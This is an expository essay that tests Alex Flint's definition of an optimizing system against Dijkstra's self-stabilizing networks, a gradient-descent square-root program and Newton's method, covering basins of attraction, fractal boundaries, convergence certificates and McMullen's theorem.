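# Self-stabilizing algorithms and iterative numerical methods as optimizing systems

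## The definition and the computational cases it is tested on

Iterative numerical methods and self-stabilizing algorithms can both reach a correct result from many starting points. An iterative method, such as Newton's method for solving equations, improves an estimate by applying the same rule repeatedly. A self-stabilizing algorithm runs on a network of machines, each of which gets information only from its neighbours, and returns the network to correct operation from any state, including one scrambled by a fault. Mathematicians and computer scientists can often prove when such computations succeed and when they fail, so they are useful test cases for the general account of optimization that Alex Flint proposed in *The ground of optimization* (2020), which is meant to cover trees and building crews as well as programs.

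Flint wrote for a debate about how to describe AI systems. Much of that debate assumed that an agent optimizes a separate world, and Flint wanted a definition without that separation. Other authors in the field were still linking to the essay in May 2026, but they have not agreed on a definition. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary from a group that works on the theory of agents, warns that the vocabulary has not settled. It reserves "optimizing system" for a system whose path goes up a given ordering of states, from worse to better. Flint's definition instead divides states into those in the target and those outside it, without ordering them.

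### Flint's definition

A state, or configuration, gives the values of everything in a system that can vary. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards a target set of states from any state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. It must also keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are changes of state that the system's own rule did not make.

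One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a sealed chamber containing builders, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone comes in and knocks down a wall, the builders put it back, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. Billiard balls rolling on a table don't meet the definition. They come to rest too, but a nudge to one ball changes where they stop, and Flint finds no set of final arrangements that the balls still reach after a nudge.

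The target must be smaller than the basin, which excludes a counterexample Daniel Filan raised against earlier definitions. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a small fraction of the possible ones, so a careless definition would count the cap as an optimizer. Flint replies that the water only stays where it already was. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the basin and the target are the same set.

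Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can perturb the system without destroying its tendency, together with the size of the perturbations it can absorb.
- Duality is the extent to which one can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily, and a growing tree does not.
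- Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a different target set by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells can send the robot's vase to another spot, whereas no such change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

The essay opens with a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1 and moves it in small steps down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. It stops when the slope is almost flat. Flint imagines someone pausing the program with a debugger and overwriting the estimate. The program continues from the new number and still ends at the square root of two, though it may take more or fewer steps. Given time to converge fully, he writes, the output matches the undisturbed output bit for bit. Most programs would not recover from such a change. A web server, for example, would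 probably crash or return a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable it was using in the middle of a request.

Flint limits the claim to the one variable that holds the estimate. He takes the starting set to be every number the computer can represent, which is too broad because a negative estimate can lead the program to the negative root. The example still contains every part of the definition, and one can check each part.

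### Iteration, fixed points and basins

Iteration means applying one rule repeatedly, using each result as the next input. One example is the rule that replaces x with x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, it produces 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Starting from 0, it produces 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Both sequences approach 2. The rule leaves 2 unchanged because 2/2 + 1 = 2, and a state that a rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

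One line of algebra proves that every start leads to 2. Subtract 2 from the new value:

(x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2

Each step therefore halves the distance to 2, whatever x was. After n steps the distance is the original distance divided by 2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The basin of attraction is the whole number line, and the target set contains only 2. The same algebra applies after interference, so if someone replaces x with 1,000 halfway through a run, the halving resumes from a distance of 998, and ten more steps bring x back to within 1 of the target.

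A fixed point does not guarantee any of this. The rule that replaces x with 2x − 2 also leaves 2 unchanged, but it doubles the distance from 2 at each step, so every run that doesn't start at exactly 2 moves away. The basin of 2 therefore contains only 2 itself, so the basin and target coincide, as they did for the bottle cap.

The small rule also illustrates Flint's other two dimensions. Repeatedly applying x/2 + c moves x toward 2c, so changing only the constant, from 1 to 3, retargets the system from 2 to 6. Changing the factor from ½ to 2 makes the rule's fixed point repel x instead of attracting it. It is natural to treat x as what is being optimized and the rule as what optimizes it. The system can then recover from any change to x but not from every change to the rule.

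### Self-stabilization

The corresponding idea for networks comes from Edsger Dijkstra. His *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974) considers machines at the nodes of a graph, where each machine has finitely many states and knows only its own state and those of its neighbours. Certain combinations of these states give a machine a "privilege", meaning permission to move, and a "daemon" picks which permitted move happens next. A global criterion separates the legitimate states of the whole network from the illegitimate ones, but no machine can check it alone. In the designs Dijkstra knew, a network that entered an illegitimate state by mistake could stay there forever, and usually did.

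Dijkstra called a network self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves from every initial state and under every sequence of choices by the daemon, with at least one machine always able to move. He also required every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state. To his knowledge, it had been an open question for more than a year whether any nontrivial system of this kind could exist, and he settled it with three constructions on a ring of machines. The trivial case was a network whose states are all legitimate. Dijkstra excluded it, as Flint excluded the bottle cap, because it has no smaller set of states to move toward.

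The name has since acquired several definitions, some of them fitted to particular applications, and *Self-Stabilization Bibliography* predicts that more will follow. The notes *Self-Stabilization* give a common definition in two parts, convergence and closure, for a condition P on the states of the network. Convergence means that the system reaches a state satisfying P from any starting state in finitely many steps. Closure means that once P holds, no step makes it false. The same notes give a broader version by Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda, in which a second condition Q restricts the starting states. The states satisfying Q form a basin that need not be the whole state space, and ordinary self-stabilization is the special case in which every state satisfies Q.

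A system can satisfy closure and still keep changing state. Dijkstra required that the network be able to get from any legitimate state to any other, so a stabilized network with several legitimate states keeps moving among them. Flint also accepts a system that ends by looping through states that all belong to the target set. His example is a satellite in orbit, but he rules this out elsewhere in the essay because a satellite that someone has pushed does not return to its old orbit. A ring of machines that resumes its proper cycle after a fault is a better example.

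The faults in question are transient, which Tixeuil (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Algorithms*, defines as faults of any kind that stop occurring after some point in the run. A fault can leave damage behind after it ends. The lecture notes *Self-Stabilization and Recovery* point out that a machine may restart with its volatile memory corrupted. Convergence from every initial state is useful because one can treat whatever the last fault left in memory as the initial state of a new run, and the proof of convergence applies to that run unchanged.

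In a review posted beneath Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy makes the same observation as a criticism of his definition. Kosoy argues that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system still in its basin must still have the tendency that the basin guarantees. This is correct for a single change to the state, and designers of self-stabilizing networks rely on it. The clause could still add something if a disturbance recurs or changes the rule the system follows. Tixeuil accordingly separates faults in an element's variables from faults in its code.

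Flint's essay does not cite the work on self-stabilization. The closest established concept he names is the attractor from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under a fixed law. The correspondence below is therefore an interpretation, and it is looser in some rows than others.

| Self-stabilization | Optimizing system | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate states | Target set | Little difference; neither is interesting if it contains every state |
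| Arbitrary initial state | Basin of attraction | Self-stabilization needs the basin to be the whole state space; an optimizing system needs only a basin larger than its target |
| Transient fault | Perturbation | A transient fault stops; the general definition sets no such limit |
| Convergence | Tendency to evolve towards the target | Convergence is certain and takes finitely many steps; "tendency" has no fixed meaning |
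| Closure | No separate term | The general definition does not explicitly require the system to stay in the target set |

Self-stabilization also resembles numerical iteration. Tixeuil compares it to convergence in mathematics, where the aim is to reach a fixed point from any initial position, and correct behaviour of the network corresponds to the fixed point. In August 1973, when he had only just begun to study self-stabilizing systems, Dijkstra wrote *The solution to a cyclic relaxation problem*, a note about points on a circle. The points have a fixed numbering but may start anywhere. Each adjustment moves one point to the middle of the clockwise path from its predecessor to its successor. Dijkstra shows that if the points take turns in a random order that neglects none of them forever, the clockwise gaps between successive points all approach the same length. This is the kind of averaging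 method numerical analysts use, and its local moves produce a global pattern.

The same averaging formula can give a different result when the points are adjusted simultaneously. Dijkstra places three points at 0, 2/3 and 1/3 of the way round the circle. One round of adjustments takes them to 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6, and the next returns them to their starting positions, so they alternate forever.

### What a proof can settle

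For most of Flint's examples, the basin is a matter of judgement. He describes the basin of the house as all possible arrangements of viable humans and building materials, and that of the tree as all configurations that contain a viable tree. Nobody could list these configurations, and the word "viable" largely assumes the outcome, since a viable tree is more or less a tree that will grow. For x/2 + 1, one can state the basin without mentioning the outcome and prove that it is correct, and a single starting number that led to a different outcome would refute the proof. The same holds for a network with finitely many states, where one could in principle check every state and every permitted move. Where the definition is vague, applying it to such cases requires choosing between readings.

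Flint writes "predictably" in one passage and "tendency" in another, and either word could cover certainty, high probability, or approach without arrival. Dijkstra's networks must reach a legitimate state in finitely many moves, whatever the daemon does. The points on the circle converge if they are adjusted in a fair order, but may not if they all move at once. In exact arithmetic, repeatedly applying x/2 + 1 brings x closer to 2 but never reaches it unless x starts there. With the usual 64-bit floating-point numbers, rounding brings a run that starts at 0 to exactly 2 on the 54th step.

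It is also unclear what should count as a perturbation. Overwriting x once has no lasting effect. But if a small amount d is added to x after every step, the run settles at 2 + 2d, measured just after each addition, and stays off target for as long as the additions continue. Altering the constant in the rule could count either as a perturbation that the system fails to survive or as the replacement of one system by another, depending on whether the state is defined to include the constant.

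Flint gives two answers about what to include in the state. In the square-root example, the states are the possible values of one variable. Later in the essay, discussing a computer that runs the same kind of method, he insists that the states are the physical arrangements of the computer's atoms, so that the part that does the optimizing is not left out. This choice affects the result. If the constant c in x/2 + c counts as part of the state, the pair (x, c) still approaches the set of pairs with x = 2c from every starting point, but it no longer approaches x = 2 from every starting point. Describing the state physically raises a further difficulty, which Daniel C sets out in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never merge into one. Many starting states can therefore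 lead to a few end states only within a part of the system, while the rest takes up the difference, for instance as heat.

The definition may be too broad. Flint accepts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak optimizing system and treats optimization as a matter of degree. But a program that sets a variable to zero over and over, forever, also has a large basin of attraction and a single target, and it undoes any change to that variable in one step.

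## Computing a square root by two different rules

Flint's square-root program and Newton's method can both recover if someone overwrites the estimate during a run, but not from the same changes. Flint published his code without working out how large a change it can recover from. Uncited figures below are new calculations from the two rules, and readers can check most of them with a calculator.

### Flint's rule

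The slope of (x² − 2)² at x is 4x(x² − 2), and the program multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 before subtracting it from x. Each pass through the loop therefore replaces x with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

Starting from 1, the first two passes give 1.004 and about 1.00798. Convergence remains slow near √2. If x equals √2 plus a small error e, the next value is √2 + 0.984e, ignoring the terms in e² and e³, so each pass removes only 1.6% of the error.

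This is linear convergence, which *The Borwein Brothers, Pi and the AGM* (Brent, 2018) describes as gaining a roughly fixed number of correct digits per step. With a factor of 0.984, each additional correct digit takes about 143 steps. A run starting from 1 takes about 1,290 steps to stop.

### Which starting numbers work

The factor in brackets, 1.008 − 0.004x², determines what happens to any starting number. It equals 1 when x² is 2, so √2 and −√2 are fixed points. It equals −1 when x² is 502. In exact arithmetic, a start at √502, about 22.4, would alternate between √502 and −√502 forever. Any start larger in absolute value moves further from zero at each step. Starting from 23, the program produces about −25, 41, −225 and 45,000. On the eighth pass it produces a number too large for the format, and Python halts with an overflow error.

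Not all starting values inside 22.4 lead to √2 either. The rule is symmetric about zero, so −1 leads to −√2. Zero is a fixed point because the slope there is zero, so the loop stops at once and returns 0. The loop also stops at once for any start within about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of zero, where the slope is below the program's threshold of 10⁻⁸. If the loop continued, a nonzero start in this range would move away from zero by 0.8% per step.

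Some positive starts overshoot. Once x exceeds √252, about 15.87, the factor is negative, so the next estimate has the opposite sign. A start of 16 jumps to −0.256 and then slowly approaches −√2. Every start from about 15.87 to 21 also ends at −√2. A start of 22 jumps to −20.4, then to 13.5, and ends at √2. Between 22 and 22.4, the two outcomes keep alternating in narrower and narrower bands. The basin of √2 therefore consists of many separate pieces, some of them negative. For example, −20 leads to √2, although 20 does not.

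These limits exclude most of Flint's starting set, which was every number the computer can represent. The standard 64-bit format covers about 2,000 doublings, such as 1 to 2 or 2 to 4, and has equally many numbers in each. The usable range, from 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 22.4 in magnitude, covers 34 of them. About 1.7% of the finite numbers in the format therefore lead to one of the two roots, and half of those, about 0.8%, lead to √2. Nearly all the rest are too small or too large. The usable range looks larger on the number line, where it includes almost everything between −22.4 and 22.4, so the size of a basin relative to the whole space depends on how one counts.

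### Whether the output is the same bit for bit

The program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸. Near √2 the slope is about 16 times the error, so the program can stop with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An undisturbed run from 1 climbs towards √2 and stops at 1.4142135617…, just below it. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 during the run, it comes down and stops at 1.4142135629…, just above √2.

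Flint's claim that the outputs match bit for bit assumed that the program had time to converge fully, but the outputs can differ even without the stopping test. Near √2, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and each step moves the estimate by 0.016 times its error. Once the error is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, the step is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, and rounding discards it. Runs that start below √2 then stay at a number below it, and runs that start above stay at a number above it, however long they continue.

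A commenter asked Flint whether the last digit would always be the same. Flint suggested setting it to zero, then conceded that most numerical algorithms are not as perfectly stable as he had claimed. Zeroing the last digit would not fix the printed program, whose two outputs already differ in the ninth decimal place. The weaker claim, that the program recovers a good approximation to √2 after a moderate positive change, is correct.

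In *The ground of optimization*, Flint presents the loop as roughly what Python does when someone calls its square-root function, which needs a small correction. According to comments in the Chromium browser project's copy of the Python source code, Python's math module exposes the standard C mathematical library. One C version of the square root, included in the Skia graphics library, generates the 53 binary digits of the result and then one more to decide the rounding. A method of this kind does not revise a digit once it is settled, so overwriting the partial result would probably spoil the answer. A 1986 draft by William Kahan and K. C. Ng, reproduced in notes in Android's copy of the code, gives an iterative alternative that uses Newton's method to compute a correctly rounded square root.

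### Newton's rule

Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 by replacing the curve with its tangent line. For √2 the function is x² − 2, whose slope at x is 2x. The tangent at x crosses zero at

x − (x² − 2)/(2x) = (x + 2/x)/2

and that crossing is the next estimate. The new estimate is the average of x and 2/x. If x is positive and too large, 2/x is too small, so the average lies between them.

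Chan and Corless (2018), in *A Random Walk through Experimental Maths*, derive the same numbers without calculus, using a method they attribute to Newton. The first estimate is 1. If √2 = 1 + s, then (1 + s)² − 2 = −1 + 2s + s² = 0. If s is small, s² is smaller still, and ignoring it gives s = 1/2 and a new estimate of 3/2. Repeating this from 3/2 gives s = −1/12 and an estimate of 17/12, and repeating it again gives 577/408. Chan and Corless credit Euler with turning this into a general method using the tangent line.

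In decimals, the first three steps from 1 give 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216. The fourth reduces the error to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², far smaller than the error Flint's program reaches in 1,290 steps. Johnson (2015), in *Square Roots via Newton's Method*, carried about 60 digits and needed seven steps from 1 to get nearly all of them right. He also shows why so few steps are enough. Convergence is quadratic close to the root, where each step squares the relative error and halves it, roughly doubling the number of correct digits.

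It doesn't follow from this that distant starts converge, because Johnson's estimate of the speed assumes a small error. For this equation an exact identity covers every start. Subtracting √2 from the new estimate, and then adding √2 to it, gives

new x − √2 = (x − √2)²/(2x)

new x + √2 = (x + √2)²/(2x)

Mathematik-Online's *Extracting Square Roots* (2016) uses the first line to prove quadratic convergence. Dividing the first line by the second cancels the 2x, so each step of Newton's rule replaces r = (x − √2)/(x + √2) with r².

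A positive x is closer to √2 than to −√2, so r is smaller than 1 in size. Repeated squaring then drives r to zero, and since r is zero only when x is √2, every positive start converges to √2. For a negative x, r is larger than 1 in size, or infinite if x is −√2. Repeated squaring makes a finite r grow without limit, so x approaches −√2. The rule fails only if it starts at 0, where it divides by zero.

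With a starting estimate of 1, r is about −0.17 at first, then 0.029, 0.00087 and 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. Johnson proves convergence from positive starting values differently, using the fact that the estimates fall steadily towards the root after the first step.

The identity extends to any quadratic equation with two distinct roots. In *Newton's Method as a Formal Recurrence*, Canary, Edquist and colleagues (2018) use the corresponding ratio to obtain a formula for the estimate after n steps that does not require computing the earlier estimates. They point to Arthur Cayley's nineteenth-century work for an exposition. Cayley and Ernst Schröder both studied complex starting values and found, according to *Dynamics of Newton maps* (2018), that each root of a quadratic attracts all the starts on its own side of the line midway between the two roots. In 1879, Cayley also noticed that equations with three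 or more distinct roots are much harder to describe.

### Overwriting the estimate

Suppose someone pauses a Newton run at 1.414216 and replaces the estimate with 50. The next estimates are 25.02, 12.55, 6.35, 3.33, 1.97, 1.49, 1.416 and 1.414215, and the ninth is within 10⁻¹² of √2. While x is large, 2/x adds almost nothing to the average, so each step roughly halves x. The number of correct digits begins to double at each step only when x is close to the root. The interruption adds a few steps but has no other effect, because the rule uses only the current estimate.

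Replacing the estimate with −1 makes the run converge to −√2 instead of √2. The next estimates are −1.5, −1.41667 and −1.414216, the negatives of those in the run from 1. All later estimates stay negative, because when x is negative, so is the average of x and 2/x.

The same overwritten values can have quite different effects on Flint's program. The table gives the result of continuing each run from the value in the first column.

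| Value written into x | Flint's program | Newton's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √2 | √2 |
| 10 | √2 | √2 |
| 16 | −√2 | √2 |
| 22 | √2 | √2 |
| 50 | Overflow error | √2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Stops at 10⁻¹⁰ | √2 |
| 0 | Stops at 0 | Division by zero |
| −1 | −√2 | −√2 |
| −20 | √2 | −√2 |

Flint's bit-for-bit claim does hold for Newton's rule. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a run from any positive number above about 10⁻³⁰⁸ settles on 1.414213562373095 and stays there, whether it starts at 1 or has its value overwritten with 50. Below that limit, 2/x overflows. The result is the 64-bit number just below the one closest to √2, so these runs agree exactly with one another but share a very small rounding error.

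Numerical analysts call a related property self-correction. In *A Fast Self-correcting π Algorithm*, Sze (2019) calls an algorithm self-correcting if it can take an approximate value and return a more accurate one. Such a method can do its early steps with few digits because later steps remove the resulting errors, while other methods must carry full precision throughout. Sze wants the property for this reason, not to handle someone interfering through a debugger.

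Newton's rule also tolerates a kind of repeated error. *How accurate does Newton have to be?* (2023) describes a square-root experiment in which each step was slightly the wrong length. With errors of up to about 1% of the step, the number of correct digits no longer doubled, but each step still cut the estimate's relative error by a factor of about 100. The target stays the same because the error in each step is proportional to the step and shrinks towards zero with it. Constant additions, like those made earlier to the rule x/2 + 1, do not shrink, so they keep the estimate off target.

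### Speed and the size of the basin

A faster rule is not always more robust, though the table might suggest it is. In Flint's program, both speed and robustness depend on the step size. With a step size of h instead of 0.001, each step multiplies the error near √2 by 1 − 16h, and estimates diverge if x² is greater than 2 + 1/(2h). A larger step therefore makes estimates diverge from closer in. If h is 0.0001, estimates up to about 70.7 do not diverge, but each step removes only 0.16% of the error near √2.

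If h is 1/16, the factor 1 − 16h is zero, and the convergence becomes quadratic. The rule is then

x(1.5 − 0.25x²)

and from 1 it gives 1.25, 1.3867, 1.4134 and 1.41421. This is a form of Newton's method as well. *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) gives a rule for the reciprocal of a square root, which comes from applying Newton's method to a different equation and needs no division except by 2. Using that rule to find 1/√(1/2), which is √2, produces exactly this formula. Its estimates blow up from any start larger in size than √10, about 3.16. This version of gradient descent gains digits about as fast as the averaging rule, and it has a much smaller basin than Flint's slow one.

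A small basin may not matter in practice. In the square-root experiment with inexact steps, the first estimate came from a straight-line formula, which gives 1.375 for √2. That value lies well inside the basin of √2 under all three rules. A programmer who controls the starting value can therefore choose a rule for its speed or for the operations it avoids. Basin size matters more when something else might change the estimate.

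### One root or two

Whether the programs recover when their estimate is overwritten with −1 depends on what counts as the target. Flint gives √2 as the only target of his program, and lists the program beside a ball in a valley with a single lowest point. But (x² − 2)² has two lowest points, at √2 and −√2. By his own classification, the program belongs with his other example, a ball in a valley with several low points, where a push may change which of them the ball reaches.

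Published statements about Newton's rule differ in the same way. Brent says that it converges to the positive square root if the start is positive. Mathematik-Online says that it converges from any start other than zero. Both are right, though the second only if −√2 counts as success.

For both rules, widening the target from √2 alone to the pair ±√2 enlarges the basin without changing the rule. Under Newton's rule, the basin of √2 is the positive numbers, so overwriting x with −1 takes the run out of it. The basin of the pair is every number except 0, so the run stays in it after the same change. Under Flint's rule, in exact arithmetic and without the stopping test, the pair attracts every start with absolute value below √502, except 0 and the isolated numbers that lead to exactly 0, such as √252.

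The tests that a programmer might use to recognize success don't single out the positive root. Chan and Corless treat each Newton estimate as the exact square root of a number close to 2. For example, 17/12 is the square root of 2 + 1/144. The difference from 2 is a good measure of how nearly an estimate solves x² = 2, but it is the same for −17/12. Flint's stopping test accepts both roots and also 0, where the function is at a local peak. Someone who wants the length of a square's diagonal needs the positive root, and has to specify that before asking whether the program is robust.

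## Where Newton's method fails to reach a root

For x² − 2, the starting points from which Newton's method fails form a single line in the complex plane, midway between the two roots. With three or more roots, the basins (the sets of starting points that lead to each root) can have fractal boundaries, and for some equations a whole region of starting points leads to no root.

### The general rule and its speed

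Newton's method solves f(z) = 0 by repeatedly replacing z with

z − f(z)/f′(z)

where f′(z) is the slope of f at z. Suppose r is a simple root, which means that f(r) = 0 and f′(r) is not 0, and let e = z − r be the current error. If f is smooth and e is small, f(z) is about f′(r)e + ½f″(r)e², and f′(z) is about f′(r) + f″(r)e. The new error is e − f(z)/f′(z). Putting this over one denominator makes the terms in e cancel, and what remains is approximately

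(f″(r)/2f′(r)) e²

So convergence is quadratic, as it was for √2, where the constant factor is about 0.35.

Newton's method converges more slowly at a repeated root. *How to Find All Roots of Complex Polynomials by Newton's Method* (Hubbard, Schleicher and Sutherland, 2001) notes that if a root occurs k times, each step near it multiplies the error by about (k − 1)/k. For x², whose root 0 occurs twice, each step halves the estimate.

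Newton's method may not converge if f is not smooth at the root. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) gives the example of the cube root function, which is infinitely steep at its only root, 0. Each Newton step replaces s with −2s, so the method diverges from every starting point except 0.

### Three basins with one boundary

The equation z³ − 1 = 0 has three simple roots, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. One of them is the number 1. Newton's rule for this equation is

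(2z³ + 1)/(3z²)

Every positive real starting point leads to 1. Rotating the starting point by 120 degrees about zero rotates every later estimate by the same angle, so every starting point on the ray from zero through a root leads to that root, however close to zero it is. All three basins therefore come arbitrarily close to zero.

Newton's rule takes −0.794, the cube root of −1/2, to 0, and it takes a small disc around −0.794 to a small region around 0. So all three basins also meet at −0.794, and at every other point that reaches 0 after some number of steps. *Symmetry Transfer to Basins and Enhancement at Basin Boundaries* (2025) proves that every boundary point of one basin is a boundary point of the other two, an arrangement mathematicians call the Wada property. The successive estimates from all the starting points near a boundary point together miss at most two points. Each basin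 contains more than two points, so some of those starting points must lead into it.

The boundary is a fractal, and *Basin Adjacency Graphs* (2026) measures how this affects sensitivity to small perturbations. The experiment took random pairs of starting points a distance ε apart and estimated how the share of pairs with different outcomes depends on ε. The share shrinks roughly as ε^0.571, which corresponds to a boundary of dimension 1.43. Making the perturbation ten times smaller makes a change of root only about 3.7 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer for a smooth boundary. *Fractal Basins of Attraction Associated with a Damped Newton's Method* describes fractal basins as typical of Newton methods rather than peculiar to this equation.

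Doyle and McMullen show in *Purely Iterative Algorithms* that Newton's method applied to zᵈ − a reaches some root from almost every starting point, meaning that the exceptions have zero area. Replacing the estimate with a random number therefore still leads to a root with probability 1, so the fractal boundary hardly matters if any root is acceptable. Near the boundary, however, even a tiny change to the estimate can prevent the method from reaching the original root.

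### A region that leads to no root

For z³ − 2z + 2, one can find a worse failure by hand. The slope is 3z² − 2. At 0 the function is 2 and the slope is −2, so the next estimate is

0 − 2/(−2) = 1

At 1 the function is 1 and the slope is 1, so the next estimate is

1 − 1/1 = 0

A run that starts at 0 therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and neither is a root.

Starting points near 0 approach the same cycle between 0 and 1. The derivative of Newton's update rule, f(z)f″(z)/f′(z)², measures how much one step magnifies a small error. It is zero at 0 because f″(z) = 6z, so an estimate a small distance e from 0 lands about 1.5e² from 1. The next step magnifies this error about six times, which puts the estimate about 9e² from 0. Starting from 0.1, every second estimate is 0.0797, 0.0522, 0.0233, 0.0048 and 0.0002.

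All real starting points between about −0.12 and 0.13 lead to the cycle, as does a region of complex starting points around them. A start at 0.5 reaches the real root, −1.769, in about seven steps. In *Complexity of deep computations via topology of function spaces*, Dueñez, Iovino and colleagues (2026) point out that long runs from the cycle's basin have no single limit. The estimate may be near 0 after an even number of steps and near 1 after an odd number.

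The cycle meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system if the target set is {0, 1}. Estimates from a larger set converge to the cycle, and the iteration returns to it after a small change to the estimate. The definition does not require the target to be what the user wanted.

One can look for such cycles by following the points where the slope of Newton's rule is zero, because every attracting cycle draws in at least one of them. For a polynomial with simple roots, these points are the roots and the points where f″ is zero. A cubic has only one point where f″ is zero, so one needs to follow only that start. For z³ − 2z + 2 it is 0, which lies on the cycle. For z³ − 1 it is also 0, but the rule sends it to infinity, where it stays, and Dueñez and colleagues conclude that no attracting cycle exists.

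An attracting cycle survives small changes to the coefficients, so cubics close to z³ − 2z + 2 have one too. *Algorithms for computing basins of attraction associated with a rational self-map* (2026) maps the cubics for which Newton's method has such cycles. These cubics occupy small regions, some shaped like the Mandelbrot set, and no large regions are visible at first sight.

### Certifying a start

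A programmer usually can't map the basins of attraction before solving an equation. Kantorovich's theorem makes it possible to prove that Newton's method will converge to a root from a particular starting point, using the first step and a bound on how fast the slope changes. The theorem also covers systems of equations, where the slope is a matrix or a more general linear operator.

*A superlinear arclength endgame for corank-one singular polynomial systems* (2026) states the theorem for a continuous function F from a subset Ω of one Banach space to another. A Banach space is a complete space with a measure of length, such as the number line. F must be continuously differentiable in the interior of Ω, and there must be positive numbers C and L for which the following hold:

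- F′(x₀), the derivative at the start x₀, has an inverse.
- The first Newton step, F′(x₀)⁻¹F(x₀), has length at most C.
- For all x and y in Ω, F′(x₀)⁻¹(F′(x) − F′(y)) has size at most L times the distance from x to y.
- 2CL is less than 1.

The theorem then uses two radii, r₋ = (1 − √(1 − 2CL))/L and r₊ = (1 + √(1 − 2CL))/L. If r₋ < r ≤ r₊ and the open ball of radius r around x₀ lies inside Ω, Newton's method stays in that ball and converges quadratically to the only root in it.

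For x² − 2 with a start of 1.5, C is 1/12 and L is 2/3, so 2CL is 1/9 and the start meets the condition 2CL < 1. The two radii, about 0.0858 and 2.914, are exactly the distances from 1.5 to √2 and to −√2. A start of 1 gives 2CL = 1 and just misses the condition. *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method* (Ferreira, 2012) requires the strict inequality only for quadratic convergence.

For z³ − 2z + 2, the starting point 0 does not satisfy the Kantorovich condition 2CL ≤ 1. The first step has length C = 1, so the ball must have a radius greater than 1. Over such a ball L is at least 3, so 2CL is at least 6.

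Smale's alpha test uses only data at the starting point, though it needs all the derivatives there. *Exact Solutions in Log-Concave Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2020) writes out its definitions. For one equation, β is the length of the first Newton step, |f(x)/f′(x)|. The number γ is the least upper bound, over all k ≥ 2, of

|f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)/(k! f′(x))|^(1/(k−1))

where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth derivative, and α is β times γ. The theorem applies to complex-analytic functions, with as many equations as unknowns and an invertible derivative at x. If

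α < (13 − 3√17)/4 ≈ 0.157671

then x is an "approximate zero". This means that Newton's method converges quadratically from the first step, cutting the original error to at most 1/2, 1/8, 1/128 and so on. *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) adds that the root lies within 2β of x.

The threshold for α cannot exceed 1/4. *alphaCertified* (2010) points out that α equals 1/4 at every nonzero start for x², where Newton's method only halves the error at each step. But α is also 1/4 for x² − 2 at a start of 1, where the method converges quadratically from the first step, so an α of 1/4 does not determine whether convergence is quadratic.

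For √2, one can calculate how much of the basin each test covers.

| Property of a positive start x | Values of x |
|---|---|
| Newton's method reaches √2 | All positive numbers |
| Kantorovich's condition 2CL < 1 holds | Above 1 |
| x is an approximate zero | About 0.71 to 4.24 |
| The alpha test certifies x | About 1.11 to 2.33 |

Failing a test therefore does not mean the run will fail. *Certification and the Potential Energy Landscape* (2014) notes this about the alpha test and adds that a few Newton steps from an approximate zero usually produce a point that passes.

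### Why a better formula can't fix every polynomial

Smale asked whether some other formula could succeed where Newton's method fails. *Families of Rational Maps and Iterative Root-Finding Algorithms* (McMullen, 1987) answered this question for purely iterative algorithms. Such an algorithm uses addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to turn a polynomial's coefficients into a rational function of z, then applies that function repeatedly to a single estimate.

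An algorithm is generally convergent for degree d if it reaches a root for an open dense set of pairs, each consisting of a degree-d polynomial and a starting point. "Dense" means that every pair has successful pairs arbitrarily close to it, and "open" means that each successful pair remains successful after small enough changes. McMullen proved that no purely iterative algorithm is generally convergent for polynomials of degree 4 or more. According to Hubbard and colleagues, any purely iterative algorithm must fail on some of these polynomials from a set of starting points with positive area.

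Newton's method isn't generally convergent for cubics, but applying it to a different function with the same roots can give an algorithm that is. For z³ − 2z + 2, that function can be the polynomial divided by 3z² − 9z + 2. Starting from 0, the new iteration gives −0.286, −0.937, −1.691 and −1.76927 instead of cycling between 0 and 1.

Doyle and McMullen explain why this can't be done for quartics. A generally convergent algorithm must use essentially the same map for nearly all polynomials of a given degree, up to a change of coordinates of the form (az + b)/(cz + d). These changes can move any three points to any other three, but they preserve a number called the cross-ratio for any four points. The roots of two quartics usually have different cross-ratios, so no single map can fit both.

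The theorem covers only algorithms that use the four arithmetic operations. *On the existence of generally convergent algorithms* (1986) shows that purely iterative algorithms can converge if they may also use complex conjugation, which reflects a point across the real axis. The theorem also does not rule out convergence from a carefully chosen starting point.

### Starting points that find every root

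For every degree d ≥ 2, Hubbard and colleagues construct a fixed set of at most 1.11 d log² d starting points, where log is the natural logarithm. For every polynomial of degree d whose roots all lie within the open disc of radius 1 around zero, Newton's method converges to each root from at least one of these points. If all the roots are real, 1.3d points are enough. The disc condition is mild, because one can bound the roots using the coefficients and then rescale the polynomial.

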